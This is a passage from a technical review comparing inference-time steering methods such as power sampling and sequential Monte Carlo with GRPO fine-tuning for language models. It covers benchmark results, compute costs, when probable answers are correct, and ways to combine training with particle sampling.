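| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 74.2 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
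| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 58.5 | 85.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 34.9 | 42.4 | 39.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH500 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 42.4 | 45.6 | 60.4 | 49.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, HumanEval | 41.5 | 42.7 | 47.0 | 47.5 | 78.1 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GPQA | 33.3 | 43.0 | 34.5 | 32.6 | 42.4 | 33.3 |

On MATH500, which resembles GRPO's training data, GRPO beat both reward-free methods on all three models. Low-temperature sampling alone gave more than half of GRPO's gain on the two Qwen models. Reward-guided SMC clearly beat GRPO on two models and tied with it on the third. On GPQA, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so most of the differences could be noise.

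The large gaps on HumanEval are less informative than they look. The GRPO model was trained on mathematics, so HumanEval tested how well that training transferred to programming. Reward-guided SMC ran unit tests on its candidate programs during generation, and Markovic-Voronov and colleagues do not say that these tests differed from the ones used for grading. If they were the same, the method could search for a program that passed the grading tests. A fairer comparison would train the GRPO model on code, or let it generate several programs and choose among them with the same tests.

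Differences in set-up also affect the results. In tests by Azizi and colleagues, the unsteered Qwen2.5-7B model scored 64.0% on HumanEval, almost twice its score in the table and already above GRPO's 56.1%. Their reported 22-point advantage for Power-SMC over GRPO on this model is therefore weak evidence about how the two methods compare. Karan and Du report an even larger advantage over GRPO, 59.8 points, with Phi-3.5-mini. This is not strong evidence against training, because GRPO had barely improved that model on MATH500, from 40.0% to 40.6%, and had lowered its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

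There is stronger evidence that frozen models keep more variety. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, Azizi and colleagues found that GRPO's pass@k levelled off near 90% after seven or eight outputs, whereas both forms of power sampling reached about 98% with 16. Power sampling would therefore be better for a user who can check several answers, though GRPO would do slightly better if the user wants only one.

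### What the extra accuracy costs

Steering needs extra computation at every query to achieve these results. Karan and Du estimate that their method, power sampling, generates $10T/(4 \times 192)$ times as many tokens as ordinary decoding, where $T$ is the output length in tokens. The multiplier is 8.84 at their average length of 679 tokens and reaches 40 at 3,072 tokens. They point out that running power sampling once over a set of problems takes about as much generation as one pass of GRPO training with eight outputs per problem. But power sampling repeats that generation for every new set of problems, whereas GRPO training is done once.

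Power-SMC processes more tokens than power sampling but takes less time, because it runs its 64 particles in parallel, while power sampling's Metropolis–Hastings steps must run one after another. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, Azizi and colleagues found that power sampling took 28.3 times as long as ordinary decoding, and Power-SMC took 1.61 times as long. A GRPO model takes about as long per token as its base model.

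Markovic-Voronov and colleagues varied the amount of computation on 82 HumanEval problems. Best-of-N and a simpler reward-guided SMC levelled off at 73%, while their full method reached 94% with about 144,000 tokens per problem. With the same number of tokens, a fine-tuned model could write at least 46 programs of the maximum permitted length. None of these papers evaluates a model fine-tuned with GRPO using that many attempts and the same tests to choose among them, so they do not show which approach makes better use of a large amount of computation.

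### When likely answers are not better answers

Power sampling can match RL only where the base model's likely answers are also its correct ones. Let $f(y)$ be 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, and write $\pi_\alpha$ for the target proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^\alpha$. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, use the identity

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[f] = \text{Cov}_{\pi_\alpha}\big(f,\ \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

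Raising $\alpha$ therefore improves accuracy on a prompt only if correct outputs for that prompt tend to have higher probability than incorrect ones.

One study tested eight decoding methods on six benchmarks, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Across different problems, a more probable answer was usually more likely to be correct. Among repeated answers to the same problem, however, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero on every benchmark except MATH500, where it was positive. The probabilities a model assigns to its answers may therefore help identify which problems it can solve, but not which of its attempts succeeded.

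No method reliably beat low-temperature sampling across the benchmarks, even when the researchers picked each method's best setting after seeing the results. Power sampling helped most on MATH500, so success there is a poor guide to other tasks. The same-problem correlations came from outputs sampled at low temperature, which had already removed many unlikely answers, so they are better evidence against further sharpening than against any sharpening.

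Fine-tuning can change which answers are likely. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the correlation between probability and correctness across problems was negative for base models but positive for fine-tuned ones. Favouring a base model's likely outputs would not steer it towards following instructions as fine-tuning does. An external reward could, if the base model followed the instructions often enough.

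All these comparisons use models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they may not carry over to much larger ones. *LUMOS* (2026) compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, and found that RLVR's advantage narrowed substantially at 32 billion parameters. It interprets this to mean that RL builds reasoning ability in smaller models but mainly makes sampling more efficient in larger ones. It did not test whether SMC could provide the same efficiency.

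### Combining training with particles

A developer can combine the two approaches by using a fine-tuned model $q$ as the proposal and correcting its remaining bias with the importance weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\tau(y)/q(y)$. The training reduces the number of particles needed. On the infilling task, the DPG model would have been a much better proposal than the guided frozen model.

The importance weights must still refer to the original base model. If a program treats the fine-tuned model as the base model and applies the same reward, it counts the reward twice. With perfect training, the new target would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{2r(y)/\beta}$, which is the same as halving $\beta$. This may increase the average reward, but it makes the program rely more heavily on a reward that may be faulty.

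If the fine-tuned model used as the proposal has almost stopped producing some kinds of solution, the rare samples of those kinds get enormous weights. One safeguard is to draw each complete output from the base model with a small probability $\epsilon$ and from the fine-tuned model otherwise. The combined proposal then gives each output $y$ a probability of at least $\epsilon\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so no weight can exceed $\tau(y)/\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an output's weight is at most ten times what it would be with the base model alone as the proposal.

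Training may also produce a value estimate. Zhao and colleagues note that PPO trains a value network alongside the model, which plays a role similar to that of $\hat V$ in SMC. They cite work that uses PPO's value network to guide a tree search during decoding. Such a network predicts how the model being trained would finish a text, so it suits that model better than it suits the frozen base model.

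Information can flow the other way too, from particles into training. To bring a model $q_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ closer to the target, a program can run SMC and then adjust $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} W^{(i)}\,\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(y^{(i)}),$$

where $W^{(i)}$ is the final weight of particle $i$, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. This is ordinary training on example texts, except that better particles count for more. Zhao and colleagues used weighted samples in a similar way to train value estimates when exact samples from the target were too rare.

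Training a model on SMC's outputs uses extra compute once instead of on every query. Generating outputs for 7,500 prompts with 16 particles each takes $120{,}000c$ of compute, and training once on one chosen output per prompt adds about $22{,}500c$. If the new model matched SMC's quality, it would save as much compute as the whole process used after 9,500 queries. Using one output per run also avoids filling the training set with particles that share the same opening.

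The improved model can then generate the next training set, and the cycle can repeat. Each cycle depends on the quality of the scores used to select its examples. Zenn and Geiping warn that a model trained to favour its own most probable answers may need to be fairly accurate already, or the training would reinforce its mistakes.
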